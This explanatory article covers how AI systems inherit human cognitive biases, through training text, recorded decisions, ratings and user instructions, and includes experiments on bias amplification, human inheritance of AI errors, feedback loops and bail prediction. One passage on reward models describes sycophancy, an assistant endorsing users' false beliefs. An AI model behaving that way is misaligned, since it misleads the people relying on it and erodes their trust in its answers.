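# How AI systems take over human cognitive biases when people delegate decisions to them

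## Cognitive biases, delegation and the ways a bias enters a machine

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, which may be arithmetic, the laws of probability, or the rule that irrelevant information should not change a choice. Psychologists have documented such biases in people since the early 1970s. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can acquire them too, because they learn from what people have written, decided and rated. People increasingly let these systems decide whom to interview, whom to release on bail and what to buy. A machine that has learned to misjudge numbers can repeat the mistake in every case it receives, whereas a manager with the same bias affects only her own cases.

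An inherited bias here is a bias in an AI system that is traceable to bias in the human text, decisions, ratings or instructions behind it. Tracing it is hard because a system can also lose a human bias, reverse it, or acquire one that none of its human sources had.

### Four biases in people

A seller who asks a high price for a used car tends to get a higher offer, even from a buyer who suspects the price is arbitrary. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. An asking price may carry some information about the car's value, but anchoring also occurs with numbers that carry none. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, then asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number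 on the wheel, and finally what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10, and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same facts are worded differently. When American shops were about to pass on the cost of card payments, the credit-card industry asked them to call the price difference a discount for cash rather than a surcharge for cards. The prices are the same under either label, but people mind a loss more than they miss a gain of the same size. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes this case and an experiment on students. One group read that a disease would kill 600 people and chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone; 72% took the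 certain option. A second group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die; 22% took the certain option, although its outcome was the same as in the first group.

Omission bias is a preference for inaction over action that persists when their outcomes are swapped. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked subjects to choose between a treatment that killed 15% of patients and leaving untreated a disease that killed 20%. In 13% of cases they chose to leave the disease untreated, explaining that they did not want to be responsible for deaths. When the two figures were swapped, only 2% chose the deadlier treatment.

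Parents face the same choice when they decide whether to vaccinate a child. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) described a flu that kills 10 in 10,000 children and asked how many deaths per 10,000 subjects would accept from a fully effective vaccine before refusing it for a child. Anyone who considers only the child's chance of survival should accept any figure below 10, but the average limit was about 5.5. The sample was only 20 people, and Ritov and Baron stress that the effect in this line of research comes from a substantial minority, while most subjects show no bias.

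Status quo bias, a preference for existing arrangements, is often hard to distinguish from a preference for inaction, because keeping things as they are usually requires no action. Ritov and Baron separated the two by asking about cases in which things would change unless somebody acted. In those cases, people cared more about whether they had to act than about whether things stayed the same. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) nonetheless found attachment to existing arrangements in the health insurance choices of Harvard employees. Among staff aged 42 to 51, 43.1% of those enrolled since 1979 or earlier held the plan that had dominated at the start of the 1980s, against 22.7% of recent joiners of the same age. Only about 3% of employees changed plan in a typical year. Some may have stayed with their plan for the sensible reason that they wanted to keep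 their doctor. The paper's questionnaires provide cleaner evidence, since students told that they had inherited an investment kept it more often than other students picked it from a neutral list.

Each of these findings depends on its standard for a correct decision, and it remains disputed whether every departure from that standard is a mistake rather than a preference people would defend.

Cognitive bias also differs from social bias, which is a systematic difference in how people are judged because of the group they belong to. A recruiter has a cognitive bias if their salary offers drift towards whatever figure an applicant mentions first, and a social bias if they mark down the same CV when it carries a woman's name. Cognitive bias can contribute to social bias, for instance if women come from worse-paid jobs, mention lower figures and so receive lower offers. *Human cognitive biases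 present in Artificial Intelligence*, a review from a psychological perspective, describes how developers of face recognition made an ordinary error of judgement by treating photographs of people in rich countries as representative of everyone. Some of the resulting collections were up to 86% white, and commercial programs trained on such collections misclassified the sex of up to a third of black women.

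### Noise, and what averaging removes

Judgements can be noisy as well as biased. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein imagine teams of friends at a shooting arcade, each team sharing one rifle. If a team's shots all land in the same place away from the bull's-eye, the team is biased, and a bystander could predict where the next shot will go. Noise is scatter without a common direction, as when different judges, or the same judge on different days, give different answers to the same case. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman recalls how far insurance underwriters disagreed about identical cases, and how little anyone had noticed. He suspects that noise does more damage than bias in many settings.

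The two add up in a simple way. *The risk of bias in denoising methods* (2022) defines bias as the average measurement minus the true value, and variance as the average squared distance of the measurements from their own mean. The mean squared error, or the average squared distance from the truth, is then

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Suppose a painting is worth 100 pounds and valuers are equally likely to say 104, 108, 112 or 116. Their mean is 110, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. The four answers lie 6, 2, 2 and 6 away from that mean, which gives a variance of (36 + 4 + 4 + 36)/4 = 20. The errors against the true value are 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the mean of their squares is 120, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. If the owner consults several valuers independently and averages their answers, the variance is divided by the number of valuers but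 the bias does not change. The expected squared error is 105 with four valuers and 101 with twenty, and no number of valuers brings it below 100.

Asking one AI system the same question twenty times runs into the same floor. Consulting twenty different systems helps only as far as their biases differ, and systems that learned from similar material tend to have correlated errors, meaning mistakes in common. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) works out the cost. In its model each evaluator's bias has a part that all evaluators share, which averaging leaves untouched, and a part that varies between them. If the varying parts have correlation $\rho$, then $k$ evaluators remove as much bias as

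$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twelve evaluators with a correlation of 0.9 do the work of 1.1. Their noise meanwhile falls to 0.29 of a single evaluator's, so the panel's verdicts look far steadier while remaining almost as biased as one member's.

### One measure for people and models

Researchers cannot detect a bias from a single answer. Someone who estimates that African countries make up 45% of the United Nations may have been influenced by the number on the wheel, or may just know little about the organization. Researchers therefore compare two groups who saw different numbers, and they test AI systems in the same way. They write a control version and a treatment version of a question that differ in one irrelevant feature, collect many answers to each, and compare the averages.

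Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 such tests for 30 biases and ran them on 20 large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Every one of the 30 biases turned up in at least some models. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 items from that collection and scored them with a formula that suits any question with $n$ ordered answer options:

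$$s = k\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{treatment}}-\bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{n-1}.$$

Here $k$ is the direction of the human bias, not the number of evaluators. It is +1 if the bias would push answers up the scale and −1 if it would push them down, so a positive $s$ always means a shift in the direction of the human bias. Dividing by $n-1$, the largest shift the scale allows, keeps $s$ between −1 and +1 and makes a 7-point question comparable with an 11-point one.

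Suppose a model rates a budget on an 11-point scale. Its answers average 5.0 in the control version and 6.5 when the text also mentions an irrelevant high figure. Anchoring would raise the rating, so $k=+1$ and $s = 1.5/10 = 0.15$.

When a question offers separate options instead of a scale, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) takes one option and subtracts the share of control answers that select it from the share of treatment answers that do. For the students' answers to the disease problem, with the "lives saved" wording as the treatment, the result is 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50.

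Across seven models, with ten answers to each version of a question to average out the noise, Kraishan found a mean score of +0.163 for anchoring and −0.336 for framing. The models followed the anchor as people do, but the change of wording moved them in the opposite direction from people, and this effect was about twice as large as the anchoring effect. A score of zero would mean that the irrelevant feature had no effect, so a strongly negative score is not a sign of good judgement. Each figure rests on only five questions, though both passed Kraishan's test for chance.

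A count of human-like answers can miss such reversals. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.8 million responses from 45 models and found answers consistent with a human bias in 17.8 to 57.3% of instances. That range shows that the problem is common, but not which way the remaining answers leaned.

Unlike the students tested in 1974, language models may have been trained on descriptions of the experiment. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six small, older models on the original wheel-of-fortune question but left it out of the rankings for that reason, relying on variants with other groups of countries and other pairs of numbers. Estimates still moved mostly towards the anchor, by amounts that differed widely between models.

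### Degrees of delegation

How much a machine's bias matters depends on how much of the choice the machine makes. Someone who needs a flight can ask an AI assistant which airlines are reliable and then search for herself, or she can have it rank the flights and show her the best five. The assistant can also fill in a booking for her to approve, or buy the ticket overnight under a standing instruction. The last two are delegation in the full sense, because the system makes the choice or prepares it so completely that the person only approves it.

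The ranked list is a deceptive borderline case. She still chooses, but she never sees the flights that the ranking left out, so she cannot notice a bias in what it discarded. The order also matters, because people scan search results from the top and spend most of their attention there, according to eye-tracking research cited in the review of human biases in AI. Even plain advice can become delegation, because people tend to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias.

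The same review, from about 2022, lists uses at every degree of delegation. Programs recommend news, jobs, health measures and romantic partners. Banks use them to grant loans, public bodies to predict crime, and hospitals to guide care for millions of patients. For programs that run unattended, the review cites estimates from 2012 and 2018 that algorithms account for most of the activity on Wall Street. The list is better evidence of how widely people delegate decisions than of how fully they do so, because it does not show how often a loan officer overrules the program. The review also predates the spread of assistants that take a request in plain words and carry out the steps themselves.

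### Training stages and the four routes

Many of the programs on that list learn in one step. A developer collects past cases, each with a recorded outcome or verdict, and fits a program that predicts the verdict from the facts of the case. Language models go through more stages.

The first way a bias can enter is through pretraining. The model learns to predict each next piece of text from what came before, using very large amounts of text and making small adjustments to its internal numbers after errors. This procedure does not separate sound reasoning from common reasoning. If people usually follow a high figure with a high estimate, a high estimate is the better prediction.

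Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, more carefully chosen data, such as requests paired with good replies. This turns a program that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. The people who choose the examples also decide, knowingly or not, what counts as a good answer.

Developers then often add a reward model. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and a separate model learns to predict those preferences as a score. Further training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. The score estimates how much people would approve of an answer, which does not always match whether the answer is correct.

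A bias can enter a machine through these stages by four routes. The first is text, because pretraining picks up patterns in how people write about numbers, risks and choices. The second is recorded decisions, when a program learns to predict verdicts that were themselves skewed. The third is ratings. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, which leads to sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. *CogBias* (2026), a set of paired tests for language models, puts biases that arise from this kind of training in a separate family.

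The fourth route is the user's own instructions, and it is the only one that requires no fault in the training. If a traveller has anchored on 400 pounds and tells her assistant to find something at about that price, even an unbiased assistant will carry out her biased request, and better training data would not prevent this.

Developers can introduce a bias into a system or fail to catch one. Software testers tend to design tests that confirm a program works. The review of human biases in AI describes research on two companies in which this tendency predicted between 60% and 93% of software defects.

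A model's biases can differ from those of the people it learned from. Kraishan's models appear to have copied anchoring and reversed framing, although a bias in the same direction as the human one does not prove that the model inherited it. Training can also create a bias. Kraishan cites work by Itzhak and colleagues in which fine-tuning on instructions introduced biases that the pretrained model had lacked. Biases can also fade, as in earlier work by Hagendorff and colleagues, also cited by Kraishan, in which human-like errors in older models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Finally, a system can amplify a bias, making it stronger than it was in the people it learned from. If officials leaned one way in 55 of 100 similar cases, a program that always gives the most likely verdict will lean that way in all 100.

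## A classifier trained on slightly biased human labels

A bias of three percentage points is hard to notice in people's judgements, but it can grow once a machine learns from them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced such a bias from people to a small image classifier, and from the classifier to new people. Their experiments included a total of 1,401 participants. In the main experiments, the researchers created the test images, so they knew every correct answer and could measure the bias exactly.

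### From 53% to 65%

Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of twelve faces, for half a second per group, and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces came from a series of 50 that changed gradually from fully sad to fully happy. Every group had a mirror version, in which face 21, for example, became face 30, so exactly half of the groups were sad on average. The participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. That share was highest in the first quarter of the task, at 56.7%, and averaged 51.9% after that.

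The researchers then trained a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns in images, on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new groups, half of them sad, it classified 65.3% as more sad, so the bias had grown from 3 points to 15. The same network trained on the correct answers was right about 96% of new groups and had a bias of only 1 point, which shows that the network's design did not cause the increase.

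### Why guessing "sad" every time can pay

The participants' answers leaned towards sadness and were noisy, matching the correct answer only 63% of the time. Glickman and Sharot suspected that the noise made the bias grow. They compared four sets of labels (the answers attached to the training images).

| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
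|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

A network trained on otherwise correct labels with a 3-point bias toward "more sad" reproduced the 3-point bias, but a network trained on random labels with the same bias answered "more sad" every time.

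Simple arithmetic explains the last row. Suppose that 53 of every 100 labels are "sad" and that nothing in the images indicates which ones. A "sad" answer is then wrong 47% of the time and a "happy" answer 53% of the time. If a program answers "sad" with probability $q$, its error rate is

$$0.47\,q + 0.53\,(1-q) = 0.53 - 0.06\,q.$$

A program that answers "sad" at the human rate, $q=0.53$, disagrees with the labels 49.8% of the time. One that always answers "sad" disagrees 47% of the time, the lowest rate for any value of $q$. Because training reduces errors, it pushes the program towards always giving the same answer. The network matched 53% of the labels but did no better than chance at identifying the true emotions.

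When the images carry information, the bias toward "sad" affects the program's answers only in unclear cases. If people label a group of beaming faces "happy" nine times out of ten, the program answers "happy". If they label a group of ambiguous faces "sad" 53% of the time, the program answers "sad" for every face in that group and in others like it.

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for how often the most accurate possible classifier assigns the majority label, assuming the data follow bell curves. If 75% of cases carry that label and the two classes lie only half a standard deviation apart, the classifier assigns it almost every time. Correcting this imbalance in any way then makes the classifier less accurate. The effect also appeared in real records on drug consumption, where 78% of cases had the majority label and a simple classifier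 assigned it to about 90%.

The formula explains only part of the effect in the face experiment. The labels were 53% "sad", and the network matched 69% of them. For images informative enough to allow that match rate, the formula predicts about 55% "sad" answers, but the network gave 65%. Some of the gap may come from the bell-curve assumption, or from chance in a test of 300 images. Leino and colleagues describe another cause. The usual training method, which adjusts a program in small steps, gives too much weight to weak clues when examples are scarce. If most of the weak clues point towards one answer, the program overuses that answer even when the labels are evenly split. This part of the bias is avoidable. Leino and colleagues removed overweighted clues from a network that labelled photographs of celebrities as attractive or not, which eliminated 95% of its prediction bias without making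 it less accurate. The four label sets in the face experiment are not enough to determine how much of the growth came from each cause.

Bias amplification also depends on the model's capacity, roughly the complexity of the patterns it can learn. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), image classifiers amplified bias least at an intermediate capacity. Models can amplify social bias too. Leino and colleagues cite a collection of labelled photographs in which women were twice as likely as men to be the person cooking. In the predictions of a model trained on those photographs, women were five times as likely.

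### People who worked with the network

Glickman and Sharot next recruited 50 new participants, who first judged 150 groups of faces alone. On average they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups with the network as a partner. In each round they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. They changed their answer in 32.7% of the rounds where the network disagreed with them.

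The participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, are better evidence that they had learned something. On average, 56.3% of these answers were "more sad", and the share rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 groups to 61.4% in the last. The participants had begun to see the faces, or at least to report them, as the network did.

In a parallel chain, people replaced the network. Fifty participants each studied 100 groups of faces along with answers from the original participants, then judged ten new groups alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the people they had learned from. When a further 50 participants worked with these people's answers, their own rate of "more sad" answers barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

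That comparison is uneven because the human partners' bias was 5 points and the network's was 15, so participants had less bias to pick up from the humans. The researchers therefore ran two more versions that misled participants about their partner. One group worked with the network but believed it was a person, and another worked with people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Answers changed after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers over baseline |
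|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

Participants gave way in about a third of disagreements if they thought their partner was an AI, even when the answers came from people. They learned more bias from the network's answers than from people's, whether the partner was described as an AI or a person. Believing the partner was an AI added to the effect as the task went on. Glickman and Sharot suggest that a network's bias is easier to learn because its answers are less noisy than people's.

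An experiment with moving dots separated bias from noise more clearly. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of the dots moved from left to right, working in turn with three programs that gave preset answers. The accurate program always gave the right figure, the biased one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and the noisy one missed by about as much but in both directions. Participants gave their own estimate before they saw the program's, so they could not copy it.

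With the biased program, participants' average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The noisy program produced no measurable bias, although it was just as inaccurate as the biased one. The accurate program reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In longer follow-ups with a single program, the biased one raised participants' estimates by 5.0 points and the accurate one cut their errors by 3.6 points. People thus took on at most about a fifth of the program's bias, but they did not realise how much it affected them, and thought the accurate program had influenced them more when the researchers measured equal influence from both.

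The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Fifty participants looked at these images in 100 sets of three, for a second and a half per set. Before and after, they chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. Participants were tested right after seeing the images and knew that they were meant to show financial managers, so some may have taken them as a hint about the expected answer. The result still shows that a social bias can pass from a widely used product to people who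 look at its output.

### Errors that outlast the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether an AI's influence ends when people stop using it. Participants diagnosed an imaginary disease from images of dark and light cells using a simple rule, such as that a majority of dark cells meant the patient was ill. A simulated AI gave advice that was correct for most images but always wrong for those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

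In an experiment with 199 participants, those who used the AI misclassified 35% of these images, against 6% for those without it. After the researchers switched the AI off, its former users still misclassified 18%, against 5% in the other group. The former users also extended the error to new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gives no answer. They classified an average of 2.9 out of five such images the way the AI's mistake would suggest, compared with 2.2 among people who had never used it.

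Practicing first without the AI did not protect people from its errors. In a further experiment, participants who began alone misclassified 7% of the critical images, then 37% once they received the AI's advice. Those who began with the advice misclassified 37%, then 33% without it, a drop too small to be statistically significant. About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the advice, so noticing that an AI makes mistakes is evidently not enough to avoid copying them.

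In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to 86 medical students, who might take a diagnostic task more seriously. Half did it with the AI and half without. The students with the AI misclassified 35% of the critical images while they received its advice and 26% after the advice stopped. The control group misclassified 1% in both phases. On images where the AI's advice had been correct, its former users did slightly better than the control group, making almost no errors compared with 2%. The students had learned from both the correct and the incorrect advice, but the task was so easy that the correct advice could improve their accuracy only slightly.

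Vicente and Matute (2026) tested the obvious remedy, a warning, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* and found mixed results. They told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. During the phase when the AI was on, the first group misclassified 13% of the critical images and the second 20%, compared with 29% among people who received neither figure. Only the first group differed reliably from the uninformed one, and only in the later part of that phase.

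In a second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be biased reduced errors. In a third, it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants misclassified 32% of the critical images and unwarned participants 35%, while people who worked alone misclassified 4%. After the AI was turned off, the figures were 15%, 24% and 6% respectively. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped people overcome the bias, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from those who had worked alone. But the evidence for this remedy is weak, because the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either.

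### From faces and cells to real decisions

All of these tasks were short and artificial, and wrong answers harmed no one. Participants generally received no feedback once the main task began, whereas doctors sometimes learn that a diagnosis was wrong. The medical students could not draw on their training because the disease did not exist. The experiments also did not test whether the learned bias lasts for days or months, which Glickman and Sharot leave open.

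The effects may also be larger outside the laboratory. In the cell task, people made the same mistakes as the AI even though they could do the task almost perfectly by themselves. Vicente and colleagues argue that a systematic error would be harder to detect in a complex medical case, particularly for a trainee. They also cite experiments in which bad advice made practising clinicians less accurate. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

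Noisy labels also occur outside laboratories. When professionals disagree as widely as the insurance underwriters Kahneman studied, their recorded decisions have the same mix of noise and slight bias that led the network to amplify the bias. A program trained on those decisions can avoid amplifying the bias if it reports a 53% chance instead of only the more likely decision, at least until someone turns the percentage into a yes or no.

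### Retraining on opinions the model has shaped

Glickman and Sharot call their result a feedback loop, but they did not train a second network on the answers of people whom the first had influenced. Those people had a bias of 11 points in their last block, compared with 3 points in the original labels, so a network trained on that block would have started from a much larger bias. The effect over many rounds of training is still uncertain, because people can also correct a model's mistakes.

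Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, set out when repeated retraining helps and when it harms. Let $u_t$ be the quality of a model's advice in round $t$, and $\Delta(u_t)$ the quality of the decisions people make with that advice. If the next model learns to copy those decisions perfectly, then

$$u_{t+1} = \Delta(u_t).$$

The advice gets better from round to round if people's decisions are better than the advice, and worse if they are worse. It stops changing once the decisions and the advice are equally good, though both may still be well short of the best possible.

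To estimate $\Delta$, the researchers gave 1,408 people a puzzle that involved choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A model suggested solutions of varying quality. People improved on many of them but sometimes submitted a worse solution than the one suggested, and paying them for performance did not help. Sühr and colleagues calculated from these results that the process would settle at about 92% of the best possible value. They did not run the successive rounds of retraining, and their puzzle allowed people to compare two solutions by adding up the values. A hospital that trains a model on its doctors' diagnoses often has no such check, so if it judges the model by how well it matches those diagnoses, it cannot tell whether the results are steadily getting better or worse.

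*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes image classifiers that were repeatedly retrained on data including labels from earlier models. Bias grew less when the first model was better calibrated, meaning that its predicted rates were closer to the actual ones. In some runs where models supplied half of the labels, the bias shrank as the data accumulated.

Political bias is harder to correct because political questions often have no correct answer. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical language models on simulated user preferences. In each pair, 90% of one model's simulated users were Democrats and 90% of the other's were Republicans. On survey questions absent from the training data, chosen because the parties disagree about them, the two models gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time,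 depending on the model family. In a small test with one run per condition, disagreement fell from 32% to 4% as feedback from the general population replaced each model's partisan feedback.

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated the whole loop, with 5,000 users who repeatedly chose among four models and gave the feedback that changed them. Small initial differences between the models grew if users cared enough about political fit and the models changed enough in response to their own users' feedback, but not under other plausible settings. The training experiment also used deliberately extreme audiences, and the study did not test whether real users would switch models because of the resulting differences.

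Bias can also grow through conversation. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) analyses how this can happen when a slightly biased model edits the messages people send one another as they form their opinions together.

The closest thing to evidence from real use comes from Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They start from a mistake in counting evidence. Suppose a chatbot learns its views from its users, and a user then takes its agreement as independent support. She has counted her own opinion twice, and the chatbot will learn from her increased confidence. In their mathematical model, $N-1$ users share one AI, which gives each user's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. The group settles on a false belief if

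$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1. The model leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge the AI gains from sources other than its users, both of which would pull the group back towards the truth.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this process in about 838,000 conversations with versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote. The trend in variety turned downwards on each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers tracked the most active users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant decline after updates. Less variety also doesn't necessarily mean more bias, and something other than retraining may have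 changed on those dates. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest that companies with their own chatbots could test the effect properly by randomising what users see.

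## Bail decisions: copying the judge or predicting the outcome

The face classifier acquired its bias because its labels were people's opinions. When Glickman and Sharot trained the same network on the correct answers, the bias almost disappeared. Most real decisions have no known correct answer, but sometimes a later event shows whether a decision was sound. Bail is the best-studied example. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides, often within minutes, whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court if released, and the court later recorded whether each released defendant did.

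A developer can build two kinds of program from bail records. One predicts the judge's decision from the facts of the case, so it also learns the judge's errors. The other predicts whether the defendant will return to court. The argument that delegation can reduce bias depends on the second kind.

### Predicting who returns to court

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018) built such a program in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Their data covered about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released 74% of them, and 15% of those released missed a court date. The program combined many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by earlier trees, to estimate each defendant's probability of missing court. It used the current charge, the criminal record, earlier missed court dates and age, but not race.

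The researchers then simulated a rule that jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, using cases that were not part of the training data. When the rule jailed as many people as the judges had, failures to appear fell by 24.7%, from 11.3 to 8.5 per 100 defendants. When it allowed as many failures as the judges had, it jailed 41.9% fewer people. Retellings often describe the first figure as a fall in crime because the paper uses "crime" as shorthand for whatever outcome judges must by law predict, which in New York was failure to appear. Rearrests also fell in the simulation, including those for violent crimes.

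### Defendants whom no judge released

A jailed defendant cannot miss a court date, so the records contain outcomes only for people whom a judge released. This is called the selective labels problem, and it affects both training the program and comparing it with judges. Suppose judges release young men only when a parent comes to the hearing, the file does not record who came, and most of the young men released return to court. The program will then rate all young men as safe, including those with no family to keep an eye on them.

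Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, whose cases are assigned largely by chance. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge 80 of a similar 100. The researchers can have the program pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and treat them as jailed. They can then compare the failures among the remaining 80 with those among the strict judge's 80, because the outcomes of all the released defendants are known.

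The program chose whom to detain much better than the strictest judges did. If those judges had picked their additional detainees by its risk predictions, they could have prevented 75.8% more failures with the same number of extra detentions, or the same number of failures with only 48.2% of the extra detentions.

This method can test only a rule that jails more people than the lenient judges do. The headline figures also depend on releasing people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to assume that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The researchers repeated the simulation assuming that the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested, as they would be if judges had noticed signs of risk at the hearing. The gains became smaller but did not disappear. The 41.9% cut in jailing is therefore more speculative than the comparison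 with strict judges.

### Too much weight on the charge

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019), attributes these numbers to what he calls Current Offense Bias, an excessive emphasis on the current charge. He considers it related to availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. In his summary of the article for Oxford Law Blogs, also titled *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019), he writes that judges treat high-risk defendants as low-risk when the current charge is minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk when it is serious. For example, a judge may release a man who has repeatedly missed court dates because he is now charged with stealing a jacket, but jail someone who has never missed one because the charge is grave.

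The program avoids both mistakes because training gives each fact the weight that best predicts the outcome. If the current charge does little to predict who will return to court, the program gives it little weight, however vivid it may be to a person in the courtroom.

The judges' error can have serious consequences with the riskiest defendants. Sunstein's later lecture, *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023), reports that judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to return to court and 62.7% were rearrested. More than four in ten did return to court, which illustrates the lecture's other theme, that algorithms do better than people across a large population without knowing what any individual will do.

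Sunstein's diagnosis is more elaborate than the evidence he based it on. He notes that Kleinberg and colleagues wrote just two brief sentences about the current charge. In the lecture he adds a second influence on judges, which he calls Mugshot Bias, drawing on work by Ludwig and Mullainathan. They found that a defendant's photograph helped to predict whether the judge would jail him, even after controlling for race, skin colour and demographics. Judges were more likely to release people who looked well groomed and people with wider or puffier faces. A program that had the photographs and learned to imitate judges would pick up both preferences.

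### A model of the expert

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists found that a simple formula fitted to imitate an expert's judgements was often more accurate than the expert. They called this technique bootstrapping. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus model of man*, used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality questionnaire. He fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's judgements, without using the true diagnoses, and most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

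The gain comes from removing noise. A formula fitted to hundreds of an expert's judgements recovers the weight the expert usually gives each factor and applies it every time, however tired or distracted the expert was on a given day. Bail decisions are noisy too. The same judge treats cases differently from day to day, according to a working paper co-authored by Mullainathan.

A small example shows what the formula leaves in place. Let $m$ be the number of court dates a defendant has missed before, and let $s$ be 1 for a serious charge and 0 for a minor one. Suppose the true risk of failure, in per cent, is

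$$10 + 15m + 5s,$$

but a judge who gives the charge too much weight estimates it as

$$10 + 5m + 25s \pm 10,$$

where the last term depends on her mood and is equally likely to be positive or negative. A program fitted to many of her estimates learns $10+5m+25s$, because her moods cancel out. A program fitted to complete records of outcomes learns the true formula.

| Defendant | True risk | Judge's estimate | Program that copies the judge | Program that predicts the outcome |
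|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor charge, two missed dates | 40% | 10% or 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Serious charge, no missed dates | 15% | 25% or 45% | 35% | 15% |

For each defendant, the judge's average squared error is 500 and the copy's is 400. The copy is more accurate, as Goldberg would have predicted, but it removes only the 100 points due to her mood and keeps the 400 due to the excessive weight she gives the charge. If only one of the two defendants can go to jail, and her mood varies independently for each case, the judge picks the right one a quarter of the time by luck, while the copy never does.

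There is a similar gap in real data. Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, compared psychologists' judgements with several formulas on the same psychiatric cases. The judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnoses, where 1 would be perfect and 0 worthless, and formulas that imitated the psychologists reached 0.31. A formula fitted to the diagnoses reached 0.46 on new cases. Dawes also tried formulas with random weights, requiring only that each fact count in the right direction, and these reached 0.30. Most of the benefit of copying these experts therefore came from applying some sensible weights consistently, and very little came from the experts' particular weights.

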